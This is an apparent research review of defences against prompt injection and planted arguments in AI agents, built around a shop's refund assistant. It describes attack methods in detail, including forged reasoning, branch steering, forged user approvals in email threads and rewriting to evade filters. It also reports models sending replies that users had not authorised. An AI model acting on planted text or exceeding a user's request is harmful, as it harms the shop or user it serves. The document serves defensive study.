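In the last row, the attacker can see the model's internals and searches for characters that make the planted instruction work. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) used the same search method, and its attacks scored above 0.80 out of 1 against StruQ on two benchmarks and 0.72 against SecAlign on one. Nasr and colleagues concluded that neither StruQ nor Meta-SecAlign gives meaningful protection against adaptive attackers. Their automated attacker succeeded mostly by imitating system prompts, which suggests that even after this training, the models could mistake document text for text from a more trusted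 source.

Liu and colleagues' study of false rules is the closest thing to a test of StruQ and SecAlign on planted reasoning. False rules with reasoning still changed many answers under both methods.

SecAlign's training examples may explain part of this. The preferred answer in each example is the one a model gives without the added instruction, because an instruction in a document should never change the answer. But a customer's argument sometimes should change it, and the refund assistant would ignore customers who were right if it were trained to answer as though every letter were missing. Training against planted arguments would need examples in which the correct answer depends on the evidence.

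Meta-SecAlign makes a model better at treating commands as content. Chen and colleagues asked their model to rephrase commands without carrying them out, and it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model. But an argument can still persuade a model that correctly treats it as content. Chen and colleagues also switched off Qwen3.6-27B's reasoning during training and testing, so their results don't show whether the method stops a model from mistaking a document's reasoning for its own.

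### Marks inside the model

A language model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Normally a word gets the same embedding whether it comes from the company or a customer, and the model has to work out the difference from the surrounding text. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed the embeddings of all words in the data, which include any outside documents. Their method takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

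(a, b) → (−b, a)

The rotation preserves the word's information but moves its embedding to a different position, so the model can distinguish data from instructions before it processes any context. An earlier method, instructional segment embeddings, instead adds a learned list of numbers for each type of source.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. The table shows the average success rate of planted commands across the models. The ordinary models also had delimiters and a prompt explaining which text was data.

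| Test | Ordinary embeddings | Segment embeddings | Rotated embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar data | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

Rotation lowered every average and did not consistently make the models less useful, but it helped some models much more than others. On the last test, nearly all the improvement came from Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B.

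The internal results help explain why rotation did better than segment embeddings. In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could distinguish instructions from data perfectly at the start of the network with either method. Segment embeddings lost most of their advantage in later layers, while rotation kept instructions and data easier to tell apart. The mark itself affected behaviour, since the model obeyed planted commands almost twice as often when Zverev and colleagues gave them the embeddings normally reserved for instructions. The study covers only commands in single exchanges and reports no attacks designed against the rotation.

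A more drastic approach reduces how much the model uses untrusted text. To process a word, a model scores the earlier words and draws more heavily on those with higher scores, a process called attention. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, add a term that depends on where the two words came from:

attention score = usual score + adjustment for the two sources

The adjustment is a large penalty when the assistant's own words attend to untrusted text. A penalty of 5, for example, would multiply an untrusted word's attention weight by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, before the model rescales the weights to add up to one.

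Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, planted commands from unfamiliar test sets succeeded at most 0.03% of the time. Two attacks optimised with full access to Llama-3-8B succeeded about half the time without a defence, but only 1.4% and 1.6% of the time with it. Fine-tuning on attack examples without the new components left the rates at 3.2% and 19.7%. Switching off the attention penalty in the finished Llama model let ordinary planted commands succeed 68% to 90% of the time, so the model's resistance depended mostly on that penalty.

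These adaptive results are much better than those of StruQ or Meta-SecAlign, but the labels in the training examples were unusually precise. They marked only the planted command as untrusted and the document around it as permitted content. Real software often can't make that distinction. The whole refund letter, for example, comes from one customer. If the shop labels the letter untrusted, the assistant may barely use it, which would reduce the influence of letter (b) but also of an honest customer's evidence. If the shop labels it permitted, the penalty doesn't apply and the false argument isn't blocked.

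Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method also suppresses legitimate text from untrusted sources, and suggest using more categories of source. They measured usefulness on general instructions, where two of the four models did about as well as the originals, one did better and Mistral-7B did worse. That test doesn't measure how well a model can use a document it has learned to ignore.

### Signed records and activity logs

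A digital signature lets software confirm who produced a text and that nobody has changed it since. If the delivery company signed its records, a customer couldn't pass off a forged record as genuine. A customer's signature on letter (b) would prove only that the customer wrote it.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* tested a defence against forged reasoning in an agent's memory that kept only notes signed by an authorised writer. Reworded forgeries still succeeded 99% of the time on both GPT models, compared with 99% and 100% without the defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 44% either way. The attacker controlled a plugin that had permission to write to memory, so the forgeries carried valid signatures and the check could not filter them out. Signing could still stop an outsider who has no valid key.

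The study's own defence is a log of the safety steps the agent has carried out, which only trusted software can add to. Each entry contains a code calculated from a secret key, the action and the previous entry's code, so an attacker can't insert or alter an entry without causing a mismatch in the codes. If the agent tries to skip a safety step because it read a note that the step was already done, the software looks for a matching entry and performs the step if there isn't one. This stopped all the forged notes on all three models and never blocked a skip when the step was in the log. With 1,000 entries, the check took about 1.5 milliseconds, while a call to the model took over a second.

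This approach fits letter (c) well. Before the shop pays, its software could require a log entry showing that the assistant had opened the delivery record for that parcel, and nothing in a letter could create that entry. Opening one record takes so little work that the shop could also have the assistant do it every time. In the study, always performing the safety step also stopped every attack, but it made the agent repeat work it had already done.

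An assistant reading letter (b) would also see the true date under either rule, but it would still have to believe the record over the customer. The log protects only decisions the shop connects to it, and it works only for claims about what the agent has done.

### Filtering tags and reasoning style

Another option is to remove whatever makes outside text look like the model's thinking, most simply by deleting thinking tags. In the Texas study by Illendula and colleagues, leaving the tags out made imitated thinking far less successful on MiniMax but made no detectable difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Deleting tags does little harm unless a document has a good reason to contain them, as a programming guide might. A filter also has to catch variants, since StruQ's tests showed that altered delimiters can work on an untrained model.

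Illendula and colleagues call tag removal unreliable and propose a classifier that flags outside text written in the deployed model's reasoning style, though they didn't build one. The closest test comes from work on agent memory. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) introduced a screening system called SENTINEL, which reduced the success rate of forged reasoning to as low as 0%, with no false alarms on 326 harmless records.

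*Proof-of-Execution Memory* reproduced SENTINEL's wording check, which looks for suspicious phrases, numerical claims and typical openings. The check stopped every obvious forgery, but reworded forgeries succeeded as often as they did without it. A language model given the list of suspicious features got a forgery past the check on its first query. The check also blocked about a third of legitimate skips, because genuine audit notes used the same wording as forgeries. SENTINEL has several layers, so the full system might do better than this one check.

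A screen for reasoning style could work better on documents than on an agent's memory, because memory contains many genuine notes that resemble a forged one, while a customer's letter rarely sounds like a reasoning trace. An attacker who evades the screen by using ordinary prose may also lose the benefit of the style, as happened when Ye and colleagues rewrote imitated thinking. In agent memory, rewording barely lowered the attack's success rate on the two GPT models but cut it by more than half on Llama-3.1-8B. The GPT agents were perhaps less affected because they already trusted anything in their memory.

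The screen could still wrongly flag worked solutions or reports that another model wrote. Attackers might also find a style that passes the classifier but that the target model still mistakes for its own. The screen would also miss letter (b), which reads like an ordinary customer letter.

### Separating harmful instructions from legitimate ones

Many detectors flag any instruction in outside text. This causes false alarms, because tools often return useful instructions. For example, a grammar checker might return an instruction for a writing assistant to simplify long sentences. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish between instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that support it, and text with no instructions.

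The classifier uses measurements of how strongly each word of the outside text attends to each word of the user's request, across all the model's layers. In the paper's examples, text with a conflicting instruction attended less to the request. One version of the classifier averages these measurements before classifying them. The other first processes each pair of words separately, which performed better but requires more computation.

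Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to create test cases for eighty agents in eight areas, including shopping and coding. AlignSentinel was much better than earlier detectors at finding conflicting instructions, and it also worked in areas that weren't in its training data. It needs the model's attention measurements, so companies that can only send text to a commercial model and receive answers can't use it.

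By their definitions, letter (b) would count as harmless text, since it contains information and an argument but no instruction. A false claim about when the thirty days begin probably would too. Even if the researchers added a category for planted arguments, attention to the user's request might not reveal them. The shop has asked the assistant to consider the date and the refund rule, so a planted argument about them could attend to the request as strongly as an honest letter would.

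### Should knowing the source lower the weight of an argument?

A mark showing who wrote a document is evidence about whether the document is true, though not proof. A careful clerk would trust a delivery record more than a letter from someone who wants a refund, even if both contain the same date.

Bayes' rule shows how much difference this can make:

odds that the date is true after reading = odds before × (chance of reading this date if it is true ÷ chance of reading it if it is false)

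Suppose a parcel is equally likely to have arrived in March or on April 2. Customers whose parcels arrived on April 2 always say so, but one in five whose parcels arrived in March also say April 2. A customer's letter giving that date then raises the odds that it is correct to 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. If the delivery company's records wrongly show April 2 for only one in a hundred March parcels, a record alone would raise the odds to 100 to 1, or about 99%. An assistant that ignores the source will give the letter too much weight or the record too little.

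Whether to trust the date depends on who supplied it, but April 20 is eighteen days after April 2 regardless of the source. The assistant should therefore give the customer's facts less weight and check the reasoning itself. A general warning to distrust marked text doesn't distinguish between the facts and the reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that models can take the source into account. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's medical study, GPT-5.4 gave far more weight to an authority's assertions than to a patient's. But those were claims without supporting reasoning, and the source appeared in the text itself, where an attacker could change it. For example, a customer might write that the delivery company had confirmed April 2. A mark added by the shop's software would help only if the assistant gave it more weight than the source claimed in the letter.

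None of the studies of marks tests whether marking the source stops a model from adopting a planted argument. A direct experiment would give the assistant letters (b) and (c) under three conditions: with no mark, with a mark naming the customer, and with a mark naming the delivery company. The assistant could open the delivery record in all three.

| Effect of the marks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
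| The customer mark reduces refunds for (c) but not (b) | The mark corrects a mistake about who wrote the text |
| Both marks reduce refunds for both letters by the same amount | The assistant distrusts all marked text |
| The customer mark reduces refunds for both letters more than the company mark does | The assistant takes the source into account |
| Neither mark changes anything | The assistant ignores the marks, or authorship doesn't matter |

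The experiment would also need honest letters, to show whether the marks had just made the assistant stricter with all letters. The attacker should be able to revise its letters after seeing how the assistant responds to the marks, because fixed attacks made StruQ look much safer than it was.

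## Does separating the reading of documents from the decision help?

With a mark, the refund assistant can see who wrote a letter, but the same model still reads the letter and decides what to do. Some designs split this work between a model that plans and acts without ever seeing the letter and another that reads the letter but can't act.

Simon Willison, a programmer, proposed this split in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues built on it in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works. A planning model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program for the whole task, which ordinary software then runs. When a step involves untrusted text, the software gives that text to a reading model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The software tags every value with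 its source and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these tags against a policy and allows or denies the call.

### The refund under a fixed plan

For the refund request, the planning model might write this:

```python
letter = read_letter(case)
eligible = ask_reader("Is a refund due under the thirty-day rule?", letter)
if eligible == "yes":
    pay_refund(case)
```

The program exists before any model reads the letter, so the letter can't add a line to it. If letter (a) also contained a demand for the shop's customer list, no step in the program would send the list. Foerster and colleagues call this control flow integrity, meaning that the planner alone determines which actions can happen, in what order and under what conditions.

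The value of `eligible` has no such protection. Given letter (b), the reading model accepts the false date and outputs "yes". The program then makes a payment that was in the plan from the start. Letter (c) could produce the same answer by leading the reading model to treat the check as already done. Even letter (a) could succeed, because a model without tools can still follow an instruction to output "yes".

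Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering. They studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can send such an agent down a planned path to a malicious site. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested 74 attack configurations in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. The attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time on an ordinary agent and 87.8% on CaMeL-NOVA, a version of CaMeL for computer use.

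The fixed plan by itself therefore made almost no difference to these branch-steering attacks. The result doesn't measure the full CaMeL system, because CaMeL-NOVA leaves out CaMeL's data policies. It omits them because a mouse click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to.

### What a label does with a "yes"

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, rely more heavily on labels. Their system, FIDES, marks all data as trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from a mixture is untrusted. The planner chooses one action at a time. The software hides untrusted text in named variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading. If the planner reads a variable, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. A typical policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it is trusted.

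The "yes" in the refund case comes from the customer's letter, so both it and any decision based on it are untrusted. Under the strict policy, the software blocks the payment. This stops all three dishonest letters from succeeding, but it also denies a refund to an honest customer with a genuine delivery slip, unless a person approves it.

Costa and colleagues suggest an exception for short answers. A yes or no carries one bit, which is too little to contain a new command, so a policy may let it trigger an action. In their example, an assistant checks emails for a meeting request and creates a calendar entry if it finds one. For a refund, however, the yes or no is the whole decision, so a planted argument can still determine the outcome under this exception.

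A better plan would take the delivery date from the delivery company's record, which the shop trusts, and have ordinary code count the days. `eligible` would then be trusted, and no letter could change it. This works because the planner can identify in advance which source settles the question. If the record is wrong, the customer would still need a person to step in.

COBRA, Zingrillo and colleagues' proposed defence, includes some of this caution. If permission for an action depends on something that only untrusted text can establish, the planner asks the user before committing to a plan. COBRA also limits what each branch of the plan may do, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. It blocked every attack in their benchmark, across 199 configurations, and kept 97% of the agent's usefulness on tasks without attacks. Such limits could stop a refund from exceeding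 the purchase price or going to a stranger's account. But the refund might still not be due, because, as Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge, their checks don't establish whether a branch's condition is true.

Labels can also go missing when untrusted text affects a result only through a condition. Suppose the program starts with `status = "approved"` and changes it to "refused" if the reading model answers "no". A letter that gets a "yes" prevents the change, so `status` keeps its trusted label even though the letter determined its value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) pointed out this gap in CaMeL's software, and CaMeL's multi-agent extension in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) has the same gap. In tests reported in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), FIDES detected 17 of 40 cases of influence through conditions. It also raised an alarm in 94 of 140 cases in which the untrusted text did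 not influence the outcome.

### The cost of strict labels

Costa and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed in AgentDojo's four simulated settings, with no attack taking place.

| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

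Hiding text in variables recovered much of the loss in three settings. Banking and Slack remained difficult, partly because more than 40% of their tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on what the data contains, compared with 5% of the office tasks. The refund request is one such task. The test didn't include the feature that restricts the reading model to short answers, so it doesn't show how safe that exception is.

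In return, the policies stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues considered real, while 152 succeeded on the undefended agent. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but they excluded these after inspection. They exclude, among others, attacks that alter the text of an answer without changing the agent's actions. A planted argument that corrupts a summary would be such an attack, so the result doesn't show that FIDES would stop it.

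*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also found drawbacks to CaMeL in tests on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. No planted instruction succeeded, but the agent completed 38.0% of tasks, down from 57.6% without a defence. In runs with one type of attack, the average time per task rose from 11 seconds to 165.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons like these are unfair to systems that use labels. In real use, many agents stop and ask a person before any consequential action, whereas benchmarks let the undefended agent go ahead. A system with labels needs to ask only when an action would break a rule. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count human approvals as well as completed tasks. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the label rules into account when planning, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than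 FIDES on AgentDojo.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document once instead of approving each action that follows. For an email with ten tasks, this means one question instead of ten. Vouching is riskier when the document contains a planted argument. If a clerk vouches for letter (b), its false date becomes trusted data. Having to approve the payment would at least give the clerk a reason to check whether it is due. The study counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that people would approve, so it doesn't show how often users would catch a false letter with either kind of question.

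Some of the restrictions on the assistant arise because labels spread to results that the untrusted text didn't influence. *Sightline* (2026) calls this "label creep" and reduces it by estimating which inputs a tool call actually used. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, its estimates scored 84.7 with a Qwen3-8B agent, against 75.8 for the best of seven alternatives. Better estimates would remove restrictions caused by letters the assistant read but didn't use, but they wouldn't settle what to do about letter (b), which does influence the decision.

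### Answering from one document at a time

When several documents address the same question, a system can limit how much each one affects the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has a model answer the question separately from each retrieved passage and then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. For short written answers, one version counts the keywords in the answers and discards rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. If a passage contains nothing relevant, the model answers "I don't know" and RobustRAG ignores that passage.

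Suppose someone asks the shop's assistant how many days customers have to request a refund, and the search software fetches five documents. The right answer is thirty, but one planted document argues for sixty. With a simple vote that ignores irrelevant documents, the result depends on the other four.

| The four honest documents | Votes for 30 | Votes for 60 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 30 | 4 | 1 | Right |
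| Two give 30, two are irrelevant | 2 | 1 | Right |
| Two give 30, one is outdated and gives 60, one is irrelevant | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| One gives 30, three are irrelevant | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| One gives 30, one is outdated and gives 60, two are irrelevant | 1 | 2 | Wrong |

The right answer is certain to win if:

honest votes for the right answer − honest votes for the runner-up > number of planted documents

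This holds whatever the planted document contains, so a persuasive argument counts for no more than a bare claim. The argument in Korn's study gave the model a reason to dismiss the correct passages beside it, but a model that reads one passage at a time can't see the others, so it can't dismiss them. The drawback is that a sound argument also gets only one vote. If the shop changed its limit from sixty days to thirty last week, four old pages would outvote the one new page that explains the change.

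Xiang and colleagues tested the method with ten passages per question, one of them planted. With Mistral-7B, they could guarantee a correct answer on 71% of 100 multiple-choice questions, compared with 81% correct without an attack. The guarantee holds whatever the planted passage says, so an adaptive attacker can't lower that figure by rewriting it. On short-answer questions, the guarantee covered only 26% to 38%, though real attacks did less damage than the worst case. On one set of short-answer questions, false passages misled ordinary Mistral-7B on 80% of questions and the keyword version on 15%.

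An attacker can still succeed by planting more passages. When five of the ten passages were planted, the guarantee fell to zero. Xiang and colleagues also leave open how to handle questions that need facts from several passages, although they suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones.

Later work has looked for better ways to combine passages. *PRA-RAG* (2026) calculates an upper limit on how far planted passages can shift the meaning of the combined result. It also requires a minimum accuracy, because a system could otherwise avoid giving the attacker's answer by refusing every question.

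Voting suits questions on which many independent sources agree. The refund assistant has only one letter and one delivery record. If each document got a vote, the customer could win by attaching two letters.

### Repeating a step with weaker text

AttriGuard, which He and colleagues introduced in March 2026, lets the agent read everything but tests each tool call before it runs. Another model rewrites the outside text to make it less able to direct the agent. The agent then repeats its latest step with the rewritten text, while its earlier actions stay the same. If the agent no longer proposes an equivalent call, AttriGuard blocks the original one.

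The rewriting has three levels. The lowest turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences. The middle level also changes sentences like "You should send the report" to "The text says the report should be sent." The highest also weakens reasons, so a payment the text calls necessary becomes one the text claims is relevant. The main tests used the middle level, which does not weaken reasons.

In those tests, four kinds of planted instruction never succeeded on any of four models. He and colleagues then ran an adaptive test on 61 cases with the highest level of rewriting. The attacker knew how AttriGuard worked and had 200 attempts per case. It succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% on Llama 3.3 70B. Three other defences on Gemini let through 30% to 82%. Raising the limit to 500 attempts didn't help the attacker against AttriGuard.

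The attacks that got through are the most relevant to planted reasoning. All of them aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker removed the commanding language until only a hint remained that the site had more information, so the rewriting had little to weaken and visiting the site looked like a sensible part of the user's task.

Letter (b) would probably get through the same way. AttriGuard is designed to preserve facts because the agent needs them, so the rewritten letter would still give April 2 as the delivery date. Even if the highest level softened "so a refund is due", the assistant could count the eighteen days itself and propose the same payment.

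He and colleagues don't claim to stop such an attack. In their example, a user asks an agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page may legitimately determine whether Alice or Bob gets the email, and AttriGuard is meant to stop an email to Carol. The refund assistant similarly chooses between paying and refusing, and letter (b) only influences that choice. He and colleagues also exclude attacks that change an answer without any tool call, such as those that put a false conclusion in a report.

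Letter (c) might be easier to catch. If the rewriting changed its finished check to "the text states that a check was done", the assistant might open the delivery record instead of paying, and the software would block the payment. But He and colleagues designed that level for text that addresses the model directly, and they didn't test imitated thinking.

The shop could instead repeat the decision without the letter. If the assistant then refused the refund, the shop would know that the letter had made the difference. Removing an honest letter with new evidence would have the same effect, so the shop would still have to check whether the date was true.

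### Asking which instructions the model means to follow

Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, have the model list the instructions it intends to follow. Their system, IntentGuard, writes the opening words of this list into the model's reasoning trace. When the model would otherwise end its reasoning, IntentGuard makes it revise the list. IntentGuard then compares each instruction with the input text to find where it came from. If an instruction matches text from an untrusted source, IntentGuard either alerts the user or masks the passage and runs the model again.

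Kang and colleagues tested IntentGuard against an attacker model that revised its text and took the target's reasoning into account. On the web-browsing benchmark Mind2Web, IntentGuard cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8.5% on Qwen3-32B and from 72.6% to 10.9% on gpt-oss-20b. It raised no false alarms on tasks without attacks, and usefulness dropped in only one of four settings, from 84% to 81%.

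However, the lists were incomplete. In a check on AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B both followed and listed 19.3% of the instructions, but followed another 10.9% without listing them. Its lists omitted more than a third of the instructions it followed.

Letter (b) contains no instruction for the assistant to list. The assistant would report that it intends to apply the shop's refund rule, the software would trace this to the shop, and the payment would go ahead. Kang and colleagues criticise systems such as CaMeL for doing little against misinformation in an email summary, but their own method has the same weakness when the misinformation contains no instruction.

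Letter (c) could trigger an alert if the assistant listed "make the payment" and the software matched it to the letter's line about the remaining payment. The match depends on the wording, so the software could raise the alert even if the assistant believed it had written the line itself.

The same approach could also apply to facts. If the assistant listed the facts behind its decision, the software could trace "arrived on April 2" to the customer's letter and have the assistant check the delivery record before paying. This would work only if models reported the facts they relied on more completely than Qwen3-32B reported its instructions.

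## Can a model tell a legitimate argument from a planted one?

When software traces a fact to the customer's letter, the shop knows what to confirm but may have no way to do so. Suppose a customer admits that the thirty days are over but writes that an employee promised an exception by phone. If the shop keeps no record of its calls, it can't tell whether the customer is honest, because a dishonest one could send the same letter.

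In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that agents will face this problem increasingly often. In one example, an email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command, and the only question is whether the department head really approved the refund. An agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore genuine approvals.

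### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. It holds that information flows appropriately when it follows the norms of its setting. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Each norm has five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend from sharing information to taking actions.

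| Parameter | Question about an agent's action | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The customer |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The customer |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The shop's, since it pays |
| Information type | What data or action does the request involve? | A refund |
| Transmission principle | Under what authority or condition may it happen? | The thirty-day rule |

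An attacker can falsify any of these. The wrong date in letter (b) makes the refund appear to meet the shop's condition. Letter (c) misstates the sender by making the customer's text look like the assistant's own check.

An agent that gets all five right still has to judge whether the action is legitimate, and an argument can sway that judgement without misstating any of the five. The customer who asks for an exception because of a hospital stay makes such an argument. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) similarly concludes that the same action can be legitimate or a violation, depending on who gave the command and what task the agent is doing.

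### Emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether current defences detect false authority by having a model write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in each pair were identical except for one clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a supplier agreement for sign-off. The department says in one version that company policy has already authorised the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements, and in the other only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contains typical injection wording, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.

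They first gave all 8,400 emails to Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two Meta classifiers that detect injections. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.59 for distinguishing neutral emails from those with a claim of authority. Both scores are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

These scores aren't surprising, because the emails didn't contain the wording these classifiers detect. A classifier trained on such pairs could probably learn to identify claims of authority. But it would also flag the true ones, because whether a claim is true depends on what the user has authorised, which isn't in the email.

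Next, they gave the emails to an assistant that could send replies. The user had asked for either a summary alone or a summary and replies. The table shows how often the assistant sent an email.

| Model | Summary only, neutral | Summary only, claimed authority | Replies allowed, neutral | Replies allowed, claimed authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
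| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

When the user wanted only a summary, the models should not have sent any replies. The original Llama model sent unauthorised replies to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority. Meta-SecAlign is the same model after training to ignore instructions added to documents, yet it replied to 88.2% of those emails.

The claim of authority added only 3 to 4 percentage points on either model. Most of the replies would have gone out without it, so these figures mainly show that both models misjudged the limits of the user's request and are poor evidence that either adopted what it read.

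Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that Meta-SecAlign's training may have covered only recognisable injection patterns, or been designed for a simpler setting in which outside text should never lead to an action. The training also made this Llama model better at calling tools, but that can't explain much of the gap, because the original already sent replies over 97% of the time when it was allowed to. The system prompt may have raised the rates for both models. It instructed the assistant to send emails without asking whenever this was appropriate and listed ordinary communication norms as one reason to send, so a model could take a short acknowledgement for ordinary courtesy.

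In a further test, the two models had to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious. The emails contained 4,300 injections written by people for a public challenge. Neither model sent an email, but the original flagged 89.8% of the injections and Meta-SecAlign only 54.6%, so the training made the model less likely to disclose them. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) found a similar pattern across 48 configurations of models and defences. Configurations with similar rates of successful attacks could differ in how faithfully they still processed the text.

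### Forged approvals

In the next experiment, an attacker could revise the emails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both the attacker and the email assistant in 150 scenarios in which the user hadn't authorised sending. The attacker had three separate tries at each scenario, with up to fifteen rounds of revision per try and feedback from a judging model after each round.

The original emails worked in 0.67% of scenarios, and the revised attack worked in 96.7%. Repetition explains only part of the increase, because the attacker's first email already succeeded in 61.4% of cases.

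The most common strategy was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email thread. In one published run, a colleague reported that the assistant had clearance to reply, but the assistant at first refused to act on this and told the user so. When the approval seemed to be in the user's own words, the assistant offered to reply. A vaguer forgery then failed because the assistant thought a formal audit record needed the user's personal sign-off. After one more revision of the forgery, the assistant sent the email.

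The assistant told the user what she had supposedly written to a colleague in an earlier email, so it had correctly identified the thread as the source of the words. It mistakenly treated the quotation as genuine, which is different from the role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied.

Without further revision, 92.6% of the best emails also worked on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4. Every success depended on an approval that the assistant couldn't check, because its only tool was for sending email. Access to the user's sent mail might have exposed many of the forgeries. A rule to send email only when the user's current request calls for it would have stopped all of them, but it would also have made the assistant ignore standing permissions that the user really had given.

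### Arguments without a forged approval

A forged approval is a false claim that the attacker doesn't need to argue for. To test arguments, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told the attacker to rely on reasons for replying and not to invent approvals, quotations or policies. The attacker could argue, for instance, that silence would harm the user, that other people were waiting or that a good assistant would handle such things itself.

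The attack rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79.0% of cases on GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn against reading much into the GPT-5.2 figure, because the attacker often broke its rules and some of the successful emails still claimed that the user had agreed. They treat the experiment as a qualitative look at how such attacks work.

In one run counted as a success by argument alone, an organiser wanted confirmation that the user would moderate a conference panel. GPT-5.2 at first only summarised the request. As the organiser gave more reasons, it began offering to reply, and in the eighth round it sent the confirmation. The last email also included a ready-made reply and addressed the assistant more or less directly, although the attacker's rules prohibited addressing the AI. It isn't clear how much the reasons contributed, because no version made the same request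 with the same ready-made reply but without the reasons.

In another run, after seven rounds of argument failed, the attacker falsely claimed to have an arrangement with the user. GPT-5.2 became more cautious and replied that it had no record of one. A false claim of approval can weaken an argument by giving the model something specific to doubt.

### Why the two errors add up to one

The theoretical part of the study concerns cases in which an assistant cannot tell a legitimate argument from a planted one, however careful it is. For example, two customers each write that an employee promised them an exception by phone. One is telling the truth and the other made it up. The letters are identical, and so is everything else the assistant can see, including the case history and the results of any checks.

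Let *p* be the probability that the assistant pays after seeing this evidence. Because it sees the same evidence in both cases, *p* has to be the same in both. It wrongly pays the dishonest customer with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest one with probability 1 − *p*:

chance of paying the dishonest customer + chance of refusing the honest one = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

An assistant that always pays makes the first error every time, and one that always refuses makes the second every time. An assistant that decides by coin toss has a 50% chance of making each error. Whatever the assistant does, at least one of the two errors has a probability of 50% or more.

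The proof makes no assumptions about how the assistant decides, so the same limit applies to a more capable model or a human clerk with the same file. A better model can help only by finding a difference between the two cases that a weaker one would miss. If there is no difference, it can only choose whether to risk accepting a planted argument or rejecting a legitimate one.

### Which error costs more?

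If an assistant can't tell forged claims from genuine ones, its chance of trusting a forged claim and its chance of rejecting a genuine one add up to one. How often it is wrong overall depends on how common forgeries are. If they are rare, an assistant that always trusts the claim will almost always be right. Always trusting could still be the worse choice, because trusting a forged claim can do far more harm than rejecting a genuine one.

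Suppose a company's assistant pays invoices when an email states that a manager has approved them. One claim in a hundred is forged. Paying a forged one loses $5,000, while refusing a genuine one costs $20 in delays and extra work. The average cost per claim is:

- always pay: 0.01 × $5,000 = $50
- always refuse: 0.99 × $20 = $19.80

Refusing is cheaper on average, although it gives the wrong answer 99% of the time. Paying at random doesn't help, because a higher chance of paying raises the average cost. Refusing remains the better policy unless fewer than about 0.4% of the claims are forged.

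Now add a free check that catches 90% of forgeries and passes every genuine claim. If the assistant pays whatever passes, only one claim in a thousand is a forgery that gets paid:

- pay if the claim passes: 0.001 × $5,000 = $5

Acting is now much cheaper than refusing. The proof still applies to forgeries that pass the check, because they look the same as genuine claims, but there are fewer of them. A check that caught only about 61% of forgeries would be enough to make paying the better choice.

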